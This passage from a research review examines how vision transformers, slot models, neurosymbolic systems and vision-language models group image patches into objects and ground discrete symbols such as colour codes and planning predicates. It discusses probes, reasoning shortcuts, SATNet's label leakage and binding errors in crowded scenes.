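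The floor seems to reflect class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and the gap hardly changed when the pairs were matched for distance or size. With a simple threshold on feature similarity, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points. A patch on part of an object, such as a mug's handle, and a patch on the rest of it were judged to belong to the same object as often as any two patches on the whole object. Among objects of equal size, occlusion made a difference of about one point or less. Without matching for size, occluded objects seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than others because they tend to be larger in ADE20K.

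Singal considers the decay close to what one would expect, since neighbouring patches have similar features, and puts more weight on the floor. But for a probe trained on balanced pairs, a score of 0.5 favours neither answer, so at the floor of 0.43 the probe rates distant parts of one object as slightly more likely to be "different" than "same".

People also find grouping harder over longer distances. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both were on the same object. The students took longer when two dots on one object were farther apart, while distance made little difference for dots on separate objects. Still, they answered correctly 90 percent of the time. Needing more effort to group over long distances is therefore compatible with seeing whole objects. The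 probe has a more serious limit, since at long range it barely distinguishes pairs on the same object from pairs on different objects.

### Separating two of a kind

Objects are hardest to separate when they belong to the same category. For this case, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) measures how often a pair of patches from one object scores higher than a pair from two objects of the same category, where chance is 50 percent. A rule that simply favored nearby patches scored 79 percent on COCO. The researchers therefore compared only pairs with the same distance and direction between their patches, which reduced this rule to chance.

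In this stricter test, the similarity of DINOv2's patch vectors scored only 56.5 percent. Its attention, which compares a query from each patch with all the patches, did much better. The best attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, scored 73.8 percent.

In such heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region, even if they look different. The researchers call the average position that a patch attends to its address. A patch that gives 0.8 of its attention to column 3 and 0.2 to column 8 has its address at column 4. When they placed two identical zebras in a picture and moved one, the addresses of its patches moved by 4.7 patches on average, while those of the other zebra moved by about 1. This head is in layer 10 of 12, although Li's team had found that late layers merge identical cars. Late layers can therefore still separate two copies by where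 their patches attend, even as their patch vectors become increasingly alike.

Part of each query encodes where to read. The researchers describe it by five numbers, the coefficients in a score for each row r and column c:

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc.

The squared terms let the score peak over a region inside the picture, such as one zebra. Clustering patches by these five numbers, without specifying the number of objects, gave a foreground ARI of 61.5 on COCO pictures with several objects of one category. Clustering the final features gave 28.9, and the slot model SPOT scored 35.6. The masks were still incomplete, with fragmented backgrounds and imprecise edges. The researchers also used labels from 102 pictures to choose the head.

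Part of the success comes from cues described by Gestalt psychologists. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs. Accuracy on DINOv2 was 98.7 percent, but it fell to 87.2 percent when they rotated or rearranged the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. Continuous outlines therefore help, though other cues account for most of the accuracy. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond to a contour continuing from one patch to the next. Switching off the five most responsive heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

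### The dispute over masked autoencoders

Singal also found almost no signal in an MAE, but checked only one layer with one probe. Several other studies suggest that learning to fill in missing patches does teach a network about objects. In Tartaglini and Lepori's test, the MAE had the highest accuracy of all the models, 99.0 percent. On the dot task of Adeli and colleagues, a small network reading the two patch vectors was right 80.7 percent of the time with an MAE, compared with 72.2 percent for the better supervised transformer and 91.9 percent for DINOv3.

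The comparison within one category is especially telling. All figures are percentages for COCO, and the last two columns give foreground ARI.

| Encoder | Patch vectors, same-object test | Attention, same-object test | Clustered final features | Clustered queries (five numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 56.5 | 73.8 | 28.9 | 61.5 |
| CLIP | 61.1 | 74.6 | 20.9 | 51.1 |
| MAE | 61.0 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
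| Supervised | 59.4 | 62.5 | 25.2 | 23.3 |

The MAE has the worst final features for grouping but ties with DINOv2 when the clustering uses its queries. The results probably conflict because two objects in an ordinary photograph usually belong to different classes. A probe can then reject many pairs by class, which favours encoders with strong class features. The studies also used networks of different sizes, so this explanation is not certain.

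Work by a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University supports the more favourable view of MAEs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, found that an MAE's internal activity separates figure from ground, even in a Kanizsa triangle, where three notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, continued training an MAE on either natural photographs or versions that kept much of the texture but scrambled the objects. The network trained on scrambled pictures was much worse at filling in the missing edges of figures like the Kanizsa triangle, with a boundary score of 0.26, compared with 0.52 for the network trained on natural photographs.

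Training still matters, since the supervised network did poorly. When Adeli and colleagues retrained supervised networks so that the similarities between their patches matched those in DINOv3, accuracy on the dot task rose by roughly 8 to 18 points. The evidence no longer supports the narrower claim that masked reconstruction fails to produce grouping.

### From grouped patches to bound features

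Knowing which patches belong together is not quite the same as knowing that the apple is red and the pear green. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the second kind of knowledge. Their pictures each contained 18 objects that combined 8 possible colours with 8 possible shapes. If O lists which combinations are present and Z is the network's representation, the share of binding information is

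β = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing Z and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's loss gives an estimate of the latter.

The initial uncertainty about binding was 39.9 bits. DINOv2's summary token, a single vector for the whole picture, reduced this to 20.6 bits, so it held 48.5 percent of the binding information. The full set of patch vectors reduced it to 3.1 bits, resolving 92.2 percent. The superposition catastrophe thus partly affects the summary token but is largely absent from the patch vectors. The objects in these pictures did not overlap, so a patch on a red square could store "red" and "square" together without any special mechanism.

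In a test on CLEVR scenes, using the summary token and the average of the patch vectors, the share of binding information beyond what the features alone explain fell from 58.7 to 45.0 percent as a lower camera made the objects overlap more. This test concerned which colour goes with which shape, so the drop does not contradict Singal's occlusion result, which concerned whether two visible patches belong to the same object.

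### Decodable, used and symbolic

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents such unused information in vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count from the object patches in the final layer, but replacing those patches' vectors with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

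The best evidence that vision transformers use grouping information comes from editing attention. In 215 pictures of several people, *Objects as Addresses* replaced the five numbers in the query of a patch on person A with those of a patch on person B. Before the edit, the head gave A 0.50 more attention than B, and afterwards it gave B 0.22 more than A. Edits of equal size that left the five numbers unchanged had almost no effect. But later heads still favoured A, so the edit changed where one head attended without changing which person the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

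Even a signal that the network uses may fall short of a symbol. "Same object" is a graded relation between pairs of patches, and such relations need not divide a scene into distinct objects. Suppose four patches lie in a row on a large object, each five patches from the next. By Singal's averages, neighbours have a same-object probability of about 0.66, but the two ends, 15 patches apart, have a probability of only about 0.53. With a threshold of 0.6, each patch is grouped with its neighbours, but the first is not grouped with the last. A further step must decide whether the patches form one object or several and give each object a discrete token. None of these experiments finds such a token. The part-whole result adds a difficulty, because a reasoner that needs the handle as a separate item cannot get it from a signal that always merges the handle with the mug.

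Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks do not learn to process information like symbols simply as a by-product of training, and that fixed weights keep ordinary networks from routing information according to context. Vision transformers are only a partial counterexample to the second point, because attention computes new routes for every image. They are a stronger counterexample to the first point for segregation, since much of the grouping appears without slots, masks or a training objective defined in terms of objects. However, these networks have not been shown to turn that grouping into separate, reusable entities, which is the part of the claim that matters most for symbols.

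## From object vectors to discrete symbols

Suppose a network has separated a red cube from its surroundings and assigned it a slot, which is a vector of perhaps 64 continuous numbers. No single number in the vector stands for "red". Another red cube, farther from the lamp, gets a slightly different vector, so a program can't count the red cubes by checking which vectors are equal. To get symbols, the system has to split each vector into attributes such as colour and shape, and reduce each attribute to one of a limited number of codes. Each code has to mean the same thing in every scene, and if people are to write rules with it, its meaning also has to match their interpretation.

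### Rounding to the nearest code

Vector quantisation is the standard way to make a vector discrete. The system keeps a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors, and replaces each incoming vector with the nearest entry. The entry's index in the list is the code.

In a small example, the part of a slot that describes colour has two numbers, and the codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). One cube's colour vector is (0.8, 0.3). Its squared distances to the entries are 0.13, 1.13 and 3.33, so its code is 1 and the decoder receives (1, 0). The other cube's vector, (0.9, −0.1), is also nearest to entry 1. The two cubes therefore have the same colour code, which a program can confirm by comparing two integers.

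The lookup makes training harder because a small change in the vector usually leaves the code unchanged, so there is no error signal to show how the vector should change. The usual remedy is to pass the decoder's error signal straight back to the vector, as if the lookup had not altered it. Extra loss terms pull each entry towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, here (0.85, 0.1), and pull those vectors towards the entry. An entry that starts far from all the vectors may never be chosen.

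A codebook for whole objects would have the same drawbacks as separate units for "red apple" and "green apple", so each attribute needs its own codebook. For CLEVR-Hard, a synthetic dataset with 137 colours, 3 shapes and 2 materials, separate codebooks need 142 entries in total, instead of one entry for each of the 822 combinations. MetaSlot's prototypes are codes for whole objects, so they have no separate colour code that a reasoner could compare between objects.

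### Blocks within a slot

The Neural Systematic Binder, which Gautam Singh, Yeongbin Kim and Sungjin Ahn introduced in 2023, divides every slot into blocks of equal size, each meant to hold one attribute. Each block has its own update network and learned concept vectors. After each update, the system replaces the block with a weighted average of its concept vectors, giving more weight to those most similar to the block.

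This is a softer operation than quantisation. With the three codebook entries above as concept vectors, the block (0.8, 0.3) has match scores of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8. A softmax turns these into weights of 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and the block becomes (0.44, 0.34), which is not one of the entries. If training makes the block and the concept vectors five times longer, the scores grow 25-fold and practically all the weight goes to the first entry. But training need not do this, so the blocks can remain continuous.

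*Neural Language of Thought Models* (Yi-Fu Wu, Minseung Lee and Sungjin Ahn, 2024) restricts each block to a single entry from its own codebook. A second network then learns to generate the codes one after another, much as a language model generates words, so the system can compose new scenes from them.

### Attributes as directions

Dividing slots into equal blocks presupposes that every attribute needs the same amount of space. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, asked instead whether ordinary slots already have a structure that reveals the attributes. Their hypothesis is that a slot is a sum of separate contributions,

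s = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + b,

where c₁ might be the colour, c₂ the shape, and b is a constant. If so, subtracting the slot of a red cube from that of an otherwise identical blue cube cancels everything except the change of colour. The same subtraction for two cylinders should then give the same vector.

The team tested this on sets of four images. The first two differ in one attribute of one object, and the other two show the same change on a different object. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two pairs' difference vectors, with changes to different attributes as a baseline.

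| Images | Slot model | Same change | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solids, 8 colours | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Plain solids, 137 colours | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Textured solids | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Scanned objects (MOVi-C) | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Perfectly additive slots would score 1 for the same change. A similarity of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so the hypothesis holds only roughly. Still, when the researchers added a difference vector to another object's slot and decoded the result, the object changed in the intended way. They attribute the low value on MOVi-C to slots that had split or merged objects, which means errors in segregation carry over to the attributes.

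An attribute also takes up more than one direction. In the first of these models, changes in colour spread over about 5 of the slot's 64 dimensions. In the textured scenes, which have 57 materials, changes in material spread over about 11 of 192 dimensions.

The team's own system, LinSlot, extracts blocks from a finished slot. It projects the slot onto 192 learned directions, and the blocks compete for these projections as slots compete for places in an image. Each block then becomes a weighted average of 64 concept vectors. Besides the reconstruction error, the training loss includes a penalty ‖s − ŝ‖, where ŝ is the sum that the blocks predict for the slot s.

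Two measures show how well this works. Disentanglement is 1 if each block holds information about only one attribute, and completeness is 1 if each attribute sits in only one block. In a study of its training choices, LinSlot scored 0.97 for disentanglement and 0.73 for completeness. Its blocks rarely mixed attributes, but a single attribute often occupied several blocks, so a program searching for the colour code could find more than one. LinSlot did better than the Neural Systematic Binder on both measures for plain solids, and about as well as the best method for textured ones.

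Gandhi and colleagues also prove that, for fixed slots and under certain conditions, the images determine the blocks up to order and a shift. The values of each attribute must form bell-shaped clusters, and the number of clusters in one block must not equal the product of the numbers in two others. A block that mixed 8 colours with 3 shapes would need 24 clusters, so it could be detected unless some attribute really had 24 values. The blocks together must also contain no more numbers than the slot. The trained models break this condition because they use at least 8 blocks of 192 numbers each for a slot of 192, so the theorem motivates the design but does not guarantee the results. LinSlot also leaves out lighting and the background, and its blocks are still averages, so a discrete code would require a further step.

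### Names from a few labels

Even a perfect set of colour codes does not come labelled with colour names. A program can detect that two objects both have code 17, but a person who writes a rule about red objects needs to know which code means "red". The codes may also not match human categories, since unsupervised learning cannot separate attributes without built-in preferences.

A small number of labels can address both problems. The slot model in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* reserves separate, fixed parts of every slot for shape, colour, size, material and position, and another for whether the slot holds an object. Most images are unlabelled and train only the reconstruction. For labelled images, the system finds the best overall matching between slots and labelled objects, then corrects each part of a slot using its object's labels. At test time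 it drops slots that probably hold no object and takes the most likely value of each attribute, which gives statements such as color(obj_1, red).

The researchers varied the share of the 70,000 CLEVR images that had labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 25% | 84.1 | 82.1 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
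| 75% | 89.4 | 89.2 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

They conclude that structural properties are easy to learn and surface properties need more data. But material is a surface property, and the model did well on it with 1 percent of the labels. The number of options probably explains part of the difference. CLEVR has eight colours but only two sizes and two materials, so guesses about size or material are right far more often.

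They then gave the statements to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Popper learned "contains a yellow sphere" from the statements of the model trained on 1 percent of the labels. For "large blue sphere and small yellow sphere", it ran out of time at 1 percent and needed about 25 percent. For "blue sphere in front of yellow cube", 25 percent was too few, but 75 percent was enough. Errors multiply when a rule involves several attributes. This last rule depends on two colours and two shapes. If mistakes were independent, all four would be right 2 percent of the time with the fewest labels, 48 percent with a quarter of them and 64 percent with three quarters.

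The names also depend on the kind of image the labels came from. After further training on textured scenes instead of CLEVR, the model recognised shape with 91 percent accuracy and size with 98.5 percent, but colour with only 22 percent.

### Learning concepts from answers

Labels for final answers are often much easier to collect than labels for concepts. For example, a driving log records whether the car stopped, but not which objects made it stop. Neurosymbolic predictors are designed to learn the concepts from these final answers. A neural network predicts which concepts are present in the input, a logical rule computes the output from them, and training adjusts the network to reduce the error in the output.

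Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review this approach with the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. One common design adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply an answer:

P(answer | image) = Σ P(concepts | image), over all concepts that imply the answer.

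Only the combination with neither concept implies "go". Its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. This result changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so ordinary training can adjust those outputs. Another design, abductive learning, works backwards from the correct answer. Among the concepts that would explain that answer, it picks those closest to the network's guess, then trains the network on them as if they were labels.

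### Twenty-seven ways to be right

If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, the correct answer is "stop", and raising the probability of either concept makes that answer more likely. The loss has no term that rewards detecting the pedestrian rather than a red light.

We can count how much freedom this leaves. The two concepts form four pairs, namely neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. A network's behaviour amounts to a map from the true pair to the predicted pair, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. To give every answer correctly, a map must send "neither" to "neither", since that is the only pair that means "go". Each of the other three pairs can go to any of the three that mean "stop", which gives 3³ = 27 possibilities. Only one of the 27 is right. These are three of them:

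| In the image | Correct map | Swapped | Everything is a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light |

The other 26 maps are reasoning shortcuts, which assign the wrong meanings to learned symbols but still produce correct final answers. More images of the same kind do not help, because every shortcut fits the training data perfectly even when the data contain all four pairs. Accuracy on test images from the same source does not reveal the problem either.

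A shortcut does no harm as long as only the stop-or-go decision matters. It becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts for another task. If an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency uses the network with the swapped concepts, the network will decide to go when there are pedestrians on the road. The network's explanations are also wrong, since it would report a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a person.

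### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the loss and the range of maps that the network can learn. The rule determines how many concept combinations share an answer. A rule that gives every combination its own answer allows no shortcuts, but if *M* combinations share an answer, they multiply the number of maps that fit by *M* to the power of *M*.

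Missing data can create shortcuts even when the rule is quite strict. In an example from the review, a network sees pictures of digits and learns only from their sums. If the training data consist of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every incorrect reading. The first new sum fixes the meaning of 5, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 then determines 2.

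The range of possible maps shrinks if the system separates the objects before naming them. In the driving example, suppose one classifier receives each object by itself and calls it a pedestrian, a red light or something else. It must call harmless objects "something else", but it can give pedestrians and red lights either of the other two names. Four classifiers therefore answer correctly, including the intended one, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. One of the three swaps pedestrians and red lights, so segregation reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

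Eliminating all shortcuts of this kind is difficult, but if none remain, then under fairly mild assumptions any predictor that adds up probabilities as above and fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts.

### Remedies and their costs

The table summarises the main remedies. "Digit sums" are benchmarks like the example above, and "logic puzzles" are benchmarks with pictures of simple shapes.

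| Remedy | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the concepts | Removed all shortcuts on digit sums and logic puzzles, but not on real driving scenes | In the worst case, someone must label every combination of concepts |
| A few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes | Same results | The examples must be typical, and concepts must form clear clusters |
| Several tasks that share concepts | Removed all shortcuts on digit sums | Answers for every task, and a well-chosen set of tasks |
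| Additional rules | Can break a particular ambiguity | Needs expertise, and impossible where the rules are fixed, as in arithmetic |
| Reconstructing the image | Keeps different digits from sharing one symbol, but not from swapping symbols | Needs a decoder, and is hard for street scenes |
| Processing objects separately | Fewer shortcuts, but some remained on one set of logic puzzles | The objects must already be separate |

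It is hard to choose tasks that rule out every wrong reading. In the example with two sums, asking which digit is larger still leaves some. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, but with only those two training examples, a network could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. The sum, the product and the comparison are all needed to fix the four digits.

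Other remedies need no labels. One encourages the network to use all concepts about equally often, and another encourages it to assign the same concepts to two altered copies of an image. Both discourage the network from merging concepts, but neither has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts. No remedy that researchers have tested on the driving benchmark removed all shortcuts.

When shortcuts cannot be avoided, a system can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains five to ten concept networks and pushes them to learn different shortcuts. Shown a pedestrian, one network may output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which shows the user that the concepts are uncertain, while every network's output still leads to "stop". The networks all give the same output for green lights,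 because the rule distinguishes them from the other concepts. A single network that treats pedestrians and red lights as independent cannot represent this uncertainty. If it gave each a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither would be 0.25, and the system would sometimes drive on. Additional labels are most useful for the uncertain concepts.

### SATNet and visual Sudoku

Learning from answers can also fail in ways that don't involve shortcuts. The best-known case is SATNet, a 2019 network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It searches for truth values that satisfy as many learned conditions as possible, replacing yes-or-no values with continuous ones so that training can adjust the conditions.

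SATNet's designers tested it on visual Sudoku, in which each of the 81 cells is a picture of a handwritten digit and a zero marks an empty cell. An image network read the digits and SATNet filled in the grid. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the system solved 63.2 percent of new ones. The apparent limit was about 75 percent, because that is how often an image network that reads 99.2 percent of digits correctly will read all of a puzzle's given digits, of which there are about 36. The system appeared to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles alone.

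In 2020, Chang, Flokas and colleagues showed in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that SATNet's training had in effect included labels for the pictured digits. The training loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including the cells that were given. SATNet passes the given cells through unchanged, so any error there came from the image network, and correcting it trained that network on the right digit for each picture. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, the system solved 0 percent of the puzzles, even among those it had trained on. When the Sudoku grids were made of numbers instead of pictures, it solved 97.6 percent whether or not the loss included the given cells.

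Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten training runs failed completely. In the other two, the image network learned to recognise digits before SATNet began to solve puzzles. In the failed runs the system found no answers at all, whereas a reasoning shortcut gives correct answers with the wrong concepts. The error in the finished grid was apparently too indirect a signal for the image network to learn from while the rules were still unknown.

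Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system by pretraining its image network with a self-supervised method. SATNet then reached full accuracy in a stricter setting that rules out any leak. They also added a proofreading step, which improved the results further and set a new record on visual Sudoku. This suggests that the image network needs some distinct categories before it can learn from the answers what those categories mean.

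### Predicates for planning

To tidy a table, a robot needs predicates rather than an exact description of every toy. Predicates are statements about objects that are either true or false, such as "the toy is in the box". Given each action's preconditions and effects, a planning program can then use these predicates to search for a sequence of actions.

Many systems start from predicates that people wrote. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, train a network to estimate from Atari game frames whether statements such as "the player is close to the enemy" are true, using labels from a program that extracts the objects from the game. Other systems generate their own predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a vision-language model proposes predicates from an example of the task, and the system keeps the set that best helps a planner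 find plans like the successful ones. But its designers simplified the perception problem, so it provides little evidence about grounding predicates in pixels.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, learn predicates from real images with a system called UniPred. People supply the types of object, the available actions, the predicates that define the goal and a few demonstrations. A pretrained detector cuts out each object, and DINOv3 turns each cut-out into a feature vector, so the system does not have to discover the objects by itself. It then works as follows:

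1. A language model, GPT-4o, suggests a predicate and guesses how each action affects it. Each guess is +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false and 0 if it has no effect.
2. A small classifier learns to decide from the object features whether the predicate holds. It has no labels for this. The loss requires its answers before and after each action to change, or stay the same, as the language model guessed.
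3. The system reports the remaining error to the language model, which revises its guesses.
4. The system keeps the predicates that let a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with little searching.

The actions take the place of labels because wrong guesses about their effects lead to contradictions. Suppose the language model guesses that picking up a toy makes the predicate "hand empty" false but putting the toy down has no effect. The robot picks up a toy, puts it in the box and picks up another. Under this guess, the predicate is false after the first pick and stays false when the robot lets go, but it must be true before the second pick can make it false. No classifier can satisfy both conditions, so the error stays high. The contradiction disappears if the guess for putting a toy down is +1, meaning that it makes the predicate true.

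However, the actions do not fully determine what the classifier learns. If we reverse all the signs, it learns "hand full" and fits the data equally well. This matters little to the planner, because the system also considers the negation of every predicate, but it shows that the name still comes from the language model, not from the images.

Some useful predicates are difficult to learn from actions because the same action does not always change them in the same way. For example, a robot may be allowed to wipe a table only when no toys are left on it, and picking up a toy meets that condition only if it was the last toy there. UniPred therefore learns the predicate "this toy is on the table" from the effects of actions, then uses it to compute "no toy is on the table" after every step of the plan. Earlier systems required each action to change a predicate in the same way every time, so they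 could not plan such tasks.

The researchers tested UniPred on two real tasks, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter, with 20 demonstrations of each. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each system made a workable plan from the images. Most test scenes held more objects than the training scenes.

| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |
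| Search for predicates without a language model | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Pix2Pred, given the correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| Pix2Pred, given the correct predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o planning directly, with hand-written constraints | 11.3 | 30.0 |

Pix2Pred uses a pretrained model to judge from the image whether each predicate holds. Without help, it failed to propose essential predicates such as "hand empty", and even with the right predicates it often judged them wrongly in cluttered scenes. The difference from UniPred therefore lies largely in grounding, since UniPred trains a classifier for each predicate on the robot's own experience. However, the two methods also find objects differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grounding.

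The second row comes from IVNTR, an earlier method that searches for the effects on its own, combined here with UniPred's handling of computed predicates. It did almost as well as UniPred, so the language model adds little to the final accuracy and mainly saves time. In a simulated task with tools, UniPred learned in 3.3 hours and IVNTR in 12.5, and both then solved every test problem. The language model's first proposals still need revision. When the researchers used them unrevised, average success on new problems in four simulated tasks fell from 94.2 to 25.0 percent.

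On the physical robot, a run scored 1 for success at the first attempt, ½ at the second, ⅓ at the third and 0 otherwise. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person choosing the robot's actions with the same cameras and movement programs scored 0.87 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues report that UniPred's remaining failures happened mostly because classifiers gave a predicate the wrong value in situations unlike the demonstrations, which led the planner to choose the wrong action.

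## Connecting words to seen objects in vision-language models

The pretrained model that judged predicates for Pix2Pred often made mistakes in cluttered scenes. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, have made such errors before. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, which a language model receives as extra tokens alongside the words. The patches are not grouped into objects, so the language model has to work out which of them belong to the thing a word describes.

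### Errors that grow with shared features

Psychologists use two kinds of visual search to study how people bind features. In the first, the target has a unique feature, like the color of a green circle among red ones, and people find it immediately however many circles there are. In the second, the target is unique only in its combination of features, as a green L is among red Ls and green Ts. People take longer with each added letter because they attend to the letters one at a time. If they have to answer before they can do this, they make binding errors, assigning a feature to the wrong object.

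Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time on both searches, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four detected the odd colour every time, even among 50 distractors. When the target was a combination of features, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Counting accuracy was also very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onwards, close to the limit of four to six objects that people can take in at a glance.

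Campbell and colleagues attribute these failures to interference between objects that share features. To test this directly, they counted feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may include a yellow X in its description. In scenes of 8 to 15 objects, the models made the most errors when describing the scenes with the most triplets.

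The counting results fit this explanation less well. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Identical objects have no features to swap, so the difficulty must be in telling the objects apart, which is a segregation problem. Image encoders have similar trouble separating two objects of the same kind.

In a visual analogy task, separating the objects for GPT-4v improved its accuracy. When pairs of objects appeared in separate images rather than in one image, accuracy rose from 85 to 100 percent for naming all the features and from 80 to 91 percent for naming the relations.

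A network with one unit for each combination, such as "red apple", would not make binding errors. Campbell and colleagues therefore take the errors as a sign that the models represent colour and shape separately, which helps them generalise. They warn that extra training on crowded scenes might remove the errors only by replacing these shared features with units for specific combinations.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Even among these older models, scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved every analogy, while Gemini Ultra 1.5 solved 56 percent, little better than guessing between the two options. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because the prompts told the models to describe each object before answering. The models could therefore go through the scene object by object, but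 describing it in words was apparently not enough.

### Positions as indices

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the cause inside one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. To complete the caption, the model had to work out which object was missing and then find that object's colour and shape.

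Just before the answer, the model's internal vector reflects the missing object's position, most clearly in layers 19 and 20. The object's colour and shape become clear only in layers 23 to 27. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers copied head outputs from the model's processing of one image into its processing of another.

Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption starts "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". The second image swaps the two objects, so the circle, which the caption has yet to name, is on the left. If a head carries the position of the unnamed object, copying its output from the second image into the model's run on the first should direct the model to the left side of the first image and push its answer towards "red". The heads with this effect were mostly in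 layers 18 to 21, and the researchers call them position ID heads.

Another test kept the positions the same but replaced the blue circle with, for example, a green star. Copying a head that carries features should then push the answer towards "green". These feature retrieval heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

The feature retrieval heads find the right patches by comparing a query with each patch's key, a vector that determines how well the patch matches. Assouel and colleagues suspected that a key is roughly the sum of a position part p and a feature part f. If so, the average difference between the keys at places A and B, taken over many images, contains only the difference in position, p_B − p_A. Adding this difference to the keys of the object at A gives

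(p_A + f_A) + (p_B − p_A) = p_B + f_A.

Subtracting p_B − p_A from the keys of the object at B gives p_A + f_B, so each object's keys contain the other's position. When the researchers made this change in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of the object at A, the model gave the colour of the object at B. The swap was 93 to 99 percent effective, depending on the two positions. It was far less effective in the earlier layers, or in all layers at once.

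The same difference vector works whatever objects occupy the two places, so the position acts as an index independent of content, like a variable in a program. This is closer to a symbol than the graded "same object" relation in image encoders. But every object in these images filled its own grid cell, so the experiment cannot distinguish an index for an object from a code for a place. That distinction would matter if objects overlapped or moved.

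The researchers also traced binding errors to these indices. They found that the position signal was weaker in grids whose objects shared colours and shapes than in grids whose objects had clearly different features. They then replaced the model's vector at layer 18 with the average vector for the same target position in the grids with clearly different objects. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly, in percent.

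| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 by 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement closed about half of the gap. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the new vector gives the model the missing object's position. The remaining half suggests that errors also arise elsewhere, perhaps when the later heads retrieve the features. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the position signal, and they studied only this model.

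### Pointing at one object at a time

Shared features also draw attention to the wrong objects. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later version of the same model, images of 50 coloured letters and asked it to find one of them. Its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

People avoid this interference by attending to objects one at a time. Molmo-7B, another open model, seems to do something similar. Its developers trained it to point by writing the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each object before it gives a count. They supervised only the text it writes and gave it no instruction about where to attend.

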